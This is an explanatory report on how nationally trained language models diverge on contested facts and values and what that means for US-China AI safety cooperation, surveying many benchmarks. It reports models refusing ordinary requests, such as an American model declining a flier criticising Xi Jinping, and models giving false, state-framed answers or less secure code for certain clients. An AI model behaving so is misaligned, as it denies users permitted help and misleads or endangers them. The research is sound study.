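# Nationally Trained AI Models, Shared Facts and International Safety Cooperation

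## What nationally trained models are and what is feared of them

A language model is a program that answers text with text. A nationally trained model is one whose developer is based in one country, uses that country's data and works under its laws and expectations. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are Chinese models, OpenAI's GPT models are American and Mistral's are French. A nationally trained model need not be built by a government or used in only one country. Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026), and people have downloaded it more than three billion times.

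Models trained in different countries give different answers to some questions about history, territory, politics and values. Rival states, chiefly the United States and China, may have to cooperate on the safety of AI systems that could do serious harm in either country. The fear is that cooperation becomes harder when each side relies on its own models for information about the world. Such cooperation includes joint evaluations, in which bodies from several countries design, run or interpret a safety test together. It also includes incident channels, such as the US-China one of September 2026, which governments agree to use to warn each other of a serious AI failure or misuse. Verification agreements let each side check whether the other keeps its commitments, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

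### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months so that it learns the patterns in them. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, reward it for the answers they want and penalise it for the ones they do not. Finally, they or another company build a service around the model, with a chat window, web search, standing instructions and often a filter that blocks certain questions or answers.

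A country can influence a model at any of these points, and at the first it can do so without an AI law. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with material that the Chinese state scripts or curates for the press. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Developers anywhere can train on such a collection, so one country's state media can end up in the training data of models built in another.

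China also regulates the data directly. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires developers to sample each source before collecting from it, and bars them from collecting if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard also covers post-training. People who label training examples must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and developers must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The service must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, and must answer everything else. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to give acceptable answers, not only to refuse.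 The standard's American translators remark that it is unclear how strictly officials can enforce the more demanding clauses.

The standard is based on the Interim Measures of 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as an extension of the country's older censorship system. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed that filing.

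The United States has a counterpart that works through government purchasing. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. An American developer can ignore both principles and still sell to the public, while a Chinese developer of a public chatbot must follow China's rules. Law is only part of a country's influence, because developers everywhere also tune their models to what customers at home expect.

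The service's own filter is the easiest mark to see. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test in which staff put questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, and twice saw text appear on the screen and then vanish. When they asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, its visible working showed 29 search results and five opened pages, some of them reports of closed accounts. Text that vanishes after the model has produced it points to a filter outside the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) makes the rough but reasonable assumption that error messages and word-for-word identical refusals come from an external filter, while refusals whose wording varies come from post-training.

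This distinction matters in practice for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. Anyone who runs such a model independently avoids the original service's filter but still gets the effects of training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models refuse a request more often when it concerns China than when the identical request concerns a foreign or fictional country. The gap also appears among open-weight models, which suggests that it comes partly from the model itself, although the experiments could not separate the model's effects from the filter's. Further training can weaken the effects of the original training. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some altered versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing's positions, but that the original lean "can still creep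 out".

### Facts, norms and five kinds of divergence

A contested fact is a factual question on which governments or publics give conflicting answers, whether or not the evidence settles it. A government can contest even something well documented. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) contains fifty fact-based claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. It includes them to distinguish models that avoid a political topic from models that avoid harm.

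A norm is a judgement of what is good, permitted or harmful. Shared facts are factual claims that people or governments on both sides accept and know the other side accepts. If two governments privately hold the same estimate of a weapon's range but neither knows that the other does, they cannot base a treaty on it.

Divergence means a systematic difference, not a single error, in how models from different countries answer the same question. There are five kinds of divergence, and studies that measure only one can miss the others.

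Refusal is the most obvious form. The model declines to answer, changes the subject or returns an error. The user gets no information about the topic but can tell that something is missing.

Readers get no such warning when a model omits a fact. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and referred instead to managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Omissions are hard to measure because someone must first decide what a full answer contains. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that enough of the other models had mentioned, so their method misses any fact that every model leaves out.

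A model may answer a question with a false statement. In Pan and Xu's tests, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Ordinary error can also produce such answers, so a single example is weak evidence. A pattern of false answers across sensitive names would be stronger evidence.

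Framing works through wording and emphasis, even if each sentence is defensible on its own. Ozerov gave models routine tasks that only touched on politics, and some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's newest image model did this too, so a model's country of origin is not a reliable guide to its political slant.

The last kind is a value judgement, where two models may agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was right. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models whether NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law. France's Mistral defended it as lawful. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, called it "a hegemonic war action". But Meta's Llama, an American model, condemned it almost as firmly as Doubao, so the models did not split between China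 and the West.

One answer can have several of these problems at once, such as official framing and factual errors. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to the same 32 politically sensitive questions. They found official framing in 94 percent of Qwen's answers and 78 percent of DeepSeek's, and factual errors in 34 percent of DeepSeek's. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of this.

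### Three test questions

Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain. No government disputes this and it doesn't depend on anyone's values, so there is no reason to expect models' answers to differ by country. If a model leaves out the effect of altitude, that is an ordinary mistake. But models sometimes refuse to answer even harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

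The number of people killed at Tiananmen Square in 1989 is contested, and the evidence has not settled it. Chinese officials at the time put the toll at about 200 to 300, including soldiers, while outside estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. A careful answer gives the range and explains where the figures come from. If two models each picked a single figure from that range, their answers could differ without either answer being demonstrably false.

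Examples of the other kinds are easy to find or construct. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, including those on Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. An answer that nobody died in the square itself would mislead by omission even if it were literally true, because most of the killing took place in the surrounding streets. The choice between "turmoil" and "massacre" is a matter of framing. Whether the government had any right to send in the army is a question of norms that casualty figures can't settle.

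The question of Taiwan's status combines several different questions. Two are factual, namely who governs the island and which states recognise that government. The government in Taipei collects the taxes and commands the army there, and most states do not recognise it. Whether Taiwan is legally a state depends on which test of statehood one applies, and lawyers and governments disagree. Who ought to rule it is a normative question.

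*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how quickly models mix these together. Some answers from a Chinese model called Taiwan "a provincial-level administrative region" of the People's Republic. That is correct as a report of Beijing's official position but false as a description of who governs the island, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence which is meant. For other prompts the service returned only an error, even when the question asked for a date ("When is Taiwan's National Day?"). The benchmark counts all six Chinese models as failures, but a pass mark on such questions depends partly on its designers' view of the right answer.

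### The feared argument

Ülgen warns that people who consult these models about world events "will inevitably be conditioned by the answers they receive". Applied to safety cooperation, this general worry becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Models from different countries answer differently on contested facts and norms.
2. National training causes this, so it will last.
3. People and officials take up the answers, so shared facts shrink.
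4. Safety cooperation needs the facts that are lost.

If all four premises hold, the spread of nationally trained models makes joint evaluations, incident channels and verification agreements harder to set up and maintain. The first premise depends on how much the models differ as well as whether they do, because models that differ on fifty topics and agree on fifty thousand still have a great deal in common. The second combines a claim about what causes the differences with a forecast that they will last. A difference that comes from the language of the question, or from a filter that a company could switch off tomorrow, might fade in a way that a difference rooted in law would not.

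The third premise is that people would believe what they read from these models, and keep believing it when newspapers, teachers and friends contradict it. Tests of models alone cannot establish this. It is the part of the argument closest to the media scholar Gregory Asmolov's account of fragmentation. The premise also has to hold for officials, who have intelligence services and expert advisers to correct them. The fourth premise is that some of the facts that are no longer shared are ones that safety bodies rely on.

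A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without the third premise. Governments may use the models themselves in safety cooperation, to grade test results, translate foreign documents and analyse incident reports. If an American and a Chinese laboratory each give the same test record to a model from their own country, and the two models score it differently, the laboratories have a dispute even if no one's beliefs have changed. US federal agencies are already deploying language models increasingly often, according to Lawfare, which cites the Government Accountability Office.

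The closest evidence on this direct route comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), in which four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. With the source hidden, average agreement stayed above 90 percent, whichever model had written the statements. The models differed most on Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's model gave statements by xAI's Grok 2 an average of only 56 percent. DeepSeek's model also gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence a score of 85 percent when the researchers attributed it to "a person", and zero when they attributed it to "a person from China". The study did not involve safety tests, and all four developers have since released newer models. The effect of attribution could still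 be relevant to safety cooperation, because an incident report from a foreign ministry always shows which country it came from.

The main objection is to premise 4 and appeals to separability, the claim that states can agree on the technical facts of safety while disagreeing about politics and history. Whether a model gave a tester working instructions for a pathogen or switched off its own monitoring does not depend on what happened in Beijing in 1989. On this view, engineers from both countries can read the same log file even if their models contradict each other about Taiwan for decades. The direct route faces the same objection, since a model with fixed views on Taiwan may still grade chemistry well.

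Defenders of the argument have two replies. One concerns the word "safety". *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of a Chinese draft from March 2024 by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the draft counts as safety both protecting people from physical harm and censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. Two governments could agree to test for "safety" and mean different things by it. They could also agree in advance to test only for physical safety, as separability predicts they would.

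The other reply is that technical facts become political once they embarrass a government. *DeepSeek for healthcare* recalls that in early 2020 Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the new coronavirus passed between people, and warns that models aligned with a state could reproduce this kind of control over information. Whether a virus spreads between people is a technical question, but it became political because of what the answer implied about the officials in charge. A serious AI accident could put a government in the same position.

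## Where models from different countries disagree about facts

On politically sensitive questions about China, Chinese models repeat Beijing's position or refuse to answer much more often than most American and European models. All the larger tests show this gap, but its size varies from test to test, partly because some Chinese models answer almost as critically as American ones, and partly because testers ask in different languages and count refusals differently.

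### Tests of Chinese models

In October 2026 Ozerov tested models from six countries for Vals AI, a company that compares language models. The models answered hundreds of open-ended, politically sensitive questions about China in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Ozerov scored each model's "pro-China lean" from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most).

Ozerov's chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. The first six are Chinese, led by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max. A South Korean model is seventh, and the other four Chinese models rank between eighth and fourteenth, along with three American ones. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and added that the United Nations, journalists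 and academics had documented the violations extensively. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still ranks sixth, so one frank answer doesn't reliably show how a family of models usually behaves.

The scores also depend on how the models are tested. When Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. Chinese models typically refused to answer less often and leaned less towards Beijing when they ran inside software for coding agents.

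The German company Aleph Alpha published a test in September 2026 with much starker results. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article, Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its grading system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, repetitions of the Chinese Communist Party's position, evasions and refusals. The Chinese models gave balanced answers to 17 to 41 percent of the questions, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for France's Mistral Small. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the faults of Chinese competitors. A balanced answer can also be wrong, for example if it gives equal weight to the claims that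 soldiers did and did not shoot civilians in Beijing in 1989.

Pan and Xu come closer to testing facts alone. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, repeated each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted refusals separately from "completely inaccurate" answers. An accurate answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested, and one about *1984* had to call it a novel and name George Orwell, requirements that can be checked without a political theory.

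The models differed much more in how often they refused to answer than in how often they were completely wrong. When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the prompts, while the others refused less than 3 percent. DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models, but two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were completely wrong only about 8 percent of the time. Most of these models date from 2023, so the figures are better evidence of how models diverge than of how much they diverge now.

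Alibaba's Qwen has recently had the most attention because many foreign companies use it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Qwen's answers do not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes measurements that two companies published the same month. Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and used a language model to grade the answers, which classed 98 of 113 answers on sensitive topics (87 percent) as censored. Interpretic does not state which model did the grading or whether a person checked it. Hirundo put 500 questions of its own to a version of Qwen made for programming and found censorship, bias or propaganda in 47 percent of answers. Both companies gain if the original looks bad, because they publish altered versions of Qwen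 that, by their own measurements, bring the figure down to about 4 percent.

In *Europe, we have a problem*, the French writer Mendès France (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 on a French hosting company's servers. The model repeated the Chinese government's position or refused to answer in 77 percent of its English responses and 44 percent of its French ones. One reply read, "June 4, 1989, is a normal date in the calendar." These percentages come from different versions of Qwen, different questions and different definitions of censorship, so averaging them would be meaningless.

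All of these tests use subjects that the testers already knew to be sensitive. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) started from ordinary news instead. They took 1,200 Chinese-language stories from a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls, on subjects from technology and entertainment to geopolitics. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn each story into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high then answered every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, producing 7,200 answers.

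DeepSeek-R1 showed more Chinese state propaganda and more anti-American sentiment than o3-mini-high, even in answers about culture and lifestyle. Its rates were highest in Simplified Chinese, lower in Traditional Chinese and close to zero in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the grading, including of OpenAI's own o3-mini-high, and was right only about 80 percent of the time in a pilot. It also marked an answer as propaganda for even a weak sign on any one of five dimensions. Still, it flagged almost nothing in DeepSeek-R1's English answers, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The bigger limit is that few of the questions have a factual answer that a government disputes, so although the experiment is good evidence that the models frame topics differently, it is weak evidence that they disagree about facts.

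Chinese official positions can also appear in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), found that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, stopped discussing that country and recited China's positions. On most general questions with no direct link to China, however, the Chinese models tested gave balanced answers. Aleph Alpha saw something similar to the recited positions when it asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. According to Jarvis AI, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's internet controls.

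### The language of the question

A model may answer the same question differently in two languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested for this in February 2026 with ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. Ko put the questions to ten American models, six Chinese models and one French model, and graded the answers personally, with a second reviewer for the ambiguous ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored ten out of ten in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both.

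The published scores show that 12 of the 17 models were inconsistent between Chinese and English, not 15 as Ko reports. Ko's figure is the number of models that fell short of full marks, and it includes Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, which passed and failed the same questions in both languages. Of the 12 inconsistent models, 11 differed by only one or two questions out of ten.

The exception was DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko calculates a probability of 0.046 that chance alone would produce such a gap, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.125. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to spread propaganda to foreigners, but admits that this is speculative. In larger tests, by contrast, Ozerov found that most models favoured China more in Simplified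 Chinese than in English, and Huang and colleagues found the same for DeepSeek-R1. The difference in script may explain part of this conflict. Ko used Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, and Ozerov found slightly fewer pro-China answers in them than in the Simplified characters used on the mainland.

Researchers can also test the effect of language by adding one in which neither side has much at stake. China Media Project's *China's global AI firewall* (2025) describes how SpeechMap, a public research project, put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI model then classified the answers as complete, evasive or refused. SpeechMap's tests of Qwen3 found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and only patchy censorship in Finnish. *Controlling information in the age of AI* instead reports almost identical results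 in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin for three Chinese chatbots, based on over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. An external filter could explain this similarity if it blocks the same topics in every language.

People mostly consult a model in their own language, so testing only in English probably understates how much the answers people get differ between countries. An official in Beijing who asks Qwen in Chinese and one in Washington who asks GPT in English could get answers that differ more than the two models' English answers do.

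### How testers count refusals

Suppose a model refuses 34 of 100 questions and misleads the user on 13 of the 66 it answers. Three figures correctly describe this result, but they measure different things. The model misleads the user on 13 percent of all questions. It misleads on 20 percent of the questions it answers, which shows how far to trust an answer when it gives one. It either refuses or misleads on 47 percent of all questions, which is how often it is no help.

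The choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose another model refuses nothing and misleads on 18 of the same 100 questions.

| What the tester counts | Model that refuses 34 | Model that refuses none |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers, out of all questions | 13% | 18% |
| Misleading answers, out of questions answered | 20% | 18% |
| Questions without a sound answer | 47% | 18% |

Ozerov lets readers of the Vals AI chart choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as +1 or is left out of the score. This choice can make the same behaviour look clearly critical of Beijing or almost neutral. If each sound answer scores -1 and each misleading one scores +1, the model that refuses 34 questions averages -0.40 when refusals count as 0, -0.61 when they are left out and -0.06 when they count as +1.

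The scoring of refusals matters most for DeepSeek. Ozerov found that its latest model often refuses political questions, whereas other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. Aleph Alpha counts a refusal as a failure to give a balanced answer, so the model could not have scored much above 33 percent even if all its other answers had been balanced.

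The problem also affects Pan and Xu's reassuring figure for BaiChuan. The model refused 60 percent of prompts and was completely wrong on about 8 percent. If that 8 percent is a share of all prompts, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about 21 percent of the prompts it answered, which is no longer close to the American models' rates.

*Model Audit* handles refusals in yet another way. It compares a model's answers about national leaders and institutions in two languages, and judge models decide which answer is more favourable. A refusal usually loses to a real answer, so if a model answers in Chinese and refuses in English, the method tends to record a more favourable view in Chinese, although the refusal expressed no view. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the prompts in one or both languages and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent, so frequent refusal is not limited to Chinese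 models. Testers can avoid most of these problems by publishing separate counts of refusals, misleading answers and sound answers.

### Russian, European, Indian and American models

Outside China, the clearest example comes from Russia. Ihor Samokhodskyi, who runs the Policy Genome project, tested six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian on seven facts about Russia's war in Ukraine, such as who committed the atrocities in Bucha. He describes the method in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*. According to Euronews (2026), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. Samokhodskyi reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused 86 percent of the English questions, or six out of seven in each case. The sample is tiny, but the evidence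 on these questions is good enough that a model without a political slant should get nearly all of them right.

StopFake reports that DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers in the same test were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers repeated Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. In a separate Estonian test, DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about Bucha and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

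American chatbots also pass on Russian state material. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in five European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, though a chatbot may cite such sources to explain Russia's position without endorsing it.

European models gave some of the strangest results. Mendès France collected 4,409 answers in October 2026, mostly from models that European companies and public bodies offer. When asked in Chinese, the French model Mistral Medium denied in 69 of 70 answers that there are camps in Xinjiang. It never did so in French or English, and American models did so in only 2 of 138 answers. A test without questions in Chinese would have missed this. This result also contrasts with Mistral Small's 92 percent in Aleph Alpha's test, although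 the models and questions differed.

Amália, a national model paid for by Portugal's government, answered "no" 26 times out of 36 when Mendès France asked about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, including 9 times out of 12 in Portuguese. EuroLLM, the European model that Amália's developers built on, never answered "no". Portugal has no national interest in denying these events. A nationally trained model can still give another country's account of the facts, so disagreements between models need not match those between their governments.

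There is little evidence on India. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, mentions an Indian version of DeepSeek that refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and rejected criticism of the government. If that is typical, retraining a foreign model can replace one country's taboos with another's. There seems to be no comparable published test of models from the Gulf states, such as Falcon from the United Arab Emirates.

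American models are also an imperfect baseline. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to some sensitive questions much as China's censored chatbots do. In one test, an Anthropic model refused to make a flier criticising Xi Jinping, citing safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 percent of the time. The tests described here include few questions for American models about facts that embarrass the United States, such as the number of civilians its drone strikes have killed. They can show that Chinese and Russian models depart from well-documented facts about their own governments, but not whether American models do the same with facts about the US government.

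### Who decides the correct answer

Ozerov defines an answer as having a pro-China lean if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. Ozerov deserves credit for being open about this viewpoint, but the definition does not measure accuracy. For example, the claim that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have left extreme poverty since 1980 agrees with an official narrative and is true. A Chinese company could define "pro-American lean" the same way and rank the same 25 models on it. Ozerov's questions also mix facts with values, so the score is better evidence for premise 1 as a whole than for the half about facts.

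The Taiwan benchmark has stricter scoring rules. Ko passes an answer only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and automatically fails it if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle" and "inalienable part". Read literally, these rules can fail an answer that accurately explains Beijing's claim and attributes it to Beijing. Ko notes that when American models failed in Chinese, their answers often included wording such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China". Such wording may frame the issue badly, but it doesn't make a false claim about who governs Taiwan.

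Other countries set their own standards for which answers are correct. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes an Estonian benchmark that covers 14 types of Russian narrative in English, Estonian and Russian. The model that grades the answers uses a standard from Propastop, a volunteer group that defends Estonia against such narratives. Chinese developers use benchmarks built from Chinese exam questions. One of them, CMMLU, has a "security study" section on subjects such as China's armaments and US military strategy, according to China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025). The US government has also evaluated DeepSeek, and it is no more neutral an evaluator than Estonia or China.

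The choice of judge model can also determine a ranking. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* ranks OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the least biased model and attributes this to the judge being a closely related model. It also scores qwen3-32b as far less biased than minimax-m2.7, whereas in Ozerov's chart a newer Qwen model leans more towards China than a newer MiniMax model. Rankings of Chinese models may change from version to version, or they may depend on the judge.

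Governments that disagree about Taiwan could still agree on part of an answer key. Chinese and American officials could both accept a correct answer to "What is Beijing's official position on Taiwan?" and another to "Which government collects taxes in Taipei?" Where the evidence is incomplete, as with the death toll of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the key could require a range with sources. Careful wording would remove some disputes but not all. Beijing has acknowledged that the facilities in Xinjiang existed but calls them vocational training centres, so a question about "camps" partly tests word choice. Asking whether the state held people there against their will would address the actual dispute, but Beijing would still reject the answer that the evidence supports.

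### How much the models agree on

Testers chose nearly all of these questions because they expected problems with the answers, so the results do not show how much the same models agree on other questions.

There seems to be no published test of the same models on both contested history and settled science, using the same languages and grading. The closest evidence comes from Pan and Xu, whose 145 topics include 30 less sensitive ones. They checked the Chinese search engine Baidu to make sure that information about these 30 was available in China. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these topics. They still concern Chinese politics, so models should agree more about chemistry.

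Two models' exam scores give a rough lower limit on how often they agree. If a Chinese and an American model each answer 90 of the same 100 science exam questions correctly, they miss at most 20 questions between them, so both must be right on at least 80. If each answers 95 correctly, the minimum rises to 90. This calculation works only for questions with one right answer. It does not cover omissions in longer explanations, or scientific questions that embarrass a government, such as the origin of the coronavirus.

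Hirundo's other experiment on Qwen suggests that politics can affect technical work too. In *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks broke into 70 percent of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. When the client was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, almost half of the programs exposed every user's private data to anyone with an account, compared with roughly a third for a neutral client.

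Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because that task had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks. Picking the largest of several noisy gaps tends to exaggerate its size. The company also cannot tell whether anyone caused the difference deliberately. A gap between the US contractor and the neutral client remained in Hirundo's altered version of the model, and the company thinks the type of organisation may matter more there than the country. Other researchers could check the result cheaply, because the model is free to download and the attacks come from a public benchmark.

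## Where models from different countries disagree about values and judgements

Models disagree about values along national lines mainly when a question concerns their developer's government. On general moral questions, Chinese and American models often give similar answers, which are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on facts, because value judgements have no answer key and a model's apparent view can change with the wording of the prompt.

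### Descriptions of political figures

Researchers cannot mark a value judgement right or wrong, so they score its stance: which side the answer takes or how favourably it treats its subject. For example, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 17 models describe 4,339 political figures in English and Chinese, without asking for opinions. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

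For a later version, Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models in the six official languages of the United Nations. They cut the list to 3,991 people because each person now needed a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. They converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them over people with the same political label, such as supporters of minority rights or critics of China. They then subtracted the overall average for each label and for each group of countries. The scores therefore show whom a country's models favour more than other models do, but not whether those models view anyone favourably in absolute terms.

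Western models were relatively favourable to figures who stood for human rights, equality and minorities, while Chinese models were particularly negative about China's critics. Models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia differed more from the rest than Chinese models did.

Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models gave much more favourable assessments of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models did the same for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the two groups differed in both developer and language, the comparison shows what typical users in each country would see but not why the answers differ.

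Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok favoured supporters of national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

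A weakness of the method is that each model rates its own writing. If a model classes its admiring description of a leader as "neutral", the score does not reflect the admiration.

### Taking sides in historical disputes

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models to judge between two countries' views of historical events. They collected 109 events, including the First Opium War and the Korean War, that each involved two of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. For each event they wrote a neutral description and one viewpoint from each of the two countries. The model had to pick the correct viewpoint, or answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong. They tested every event three times on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and GigaChat-Max, from the Russian bank Sberbank.

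Models sometimes sided against their home country. The Russian model GigaChat took the American side in 64 percent of its answers about disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union. On disputes between the United States and China, the Chinese model Qwen most often answered that both sides were equally correct, but it took the American side somewhat more often than the Chinese one (31 percent against 21). Each of these US-China percentages is based on 42 answers about only 14 events.

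The models' choices also changed a great deal with the prompt. Salnikov and colleagues first left out which country each viewpoint came from, then named the countries, and in another version told the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot".

| Share of answers taking the American side against China | Countries not named | Countries named | "Chinese patriot", countries not named |
|---|---|---|---|
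| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 71% | 5% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31% | 24% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 38% | 0% |

GigaChat appeared strongly pro-American under the first prompt but cautious under the second, when it mostly answered that both sides were equally correct. The patriot prompt shows that all four models can argue for China when told to, but it is weak evidence of how they answer ordinary users, who rarely give such instructions.

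Salnikov and colleagues also swapped the country names so that each viewpoint carried the wrong label. Llama then rejected both viewpoints in 76 percent of its answers, up from 5 percent. The swapped labels may have confused the model, or it may have detected that they didn't fit the history.

### Political issues of today

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested stability more broadly by asking nine models about 24 issues, from women's rights to Kashmir. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. A small Llama model classified the answers and xAI's Grok 3 mini checked the labels, though both were also among the nine models tested. Human reviewers found 58 of 60 randomly sampled labels correct.

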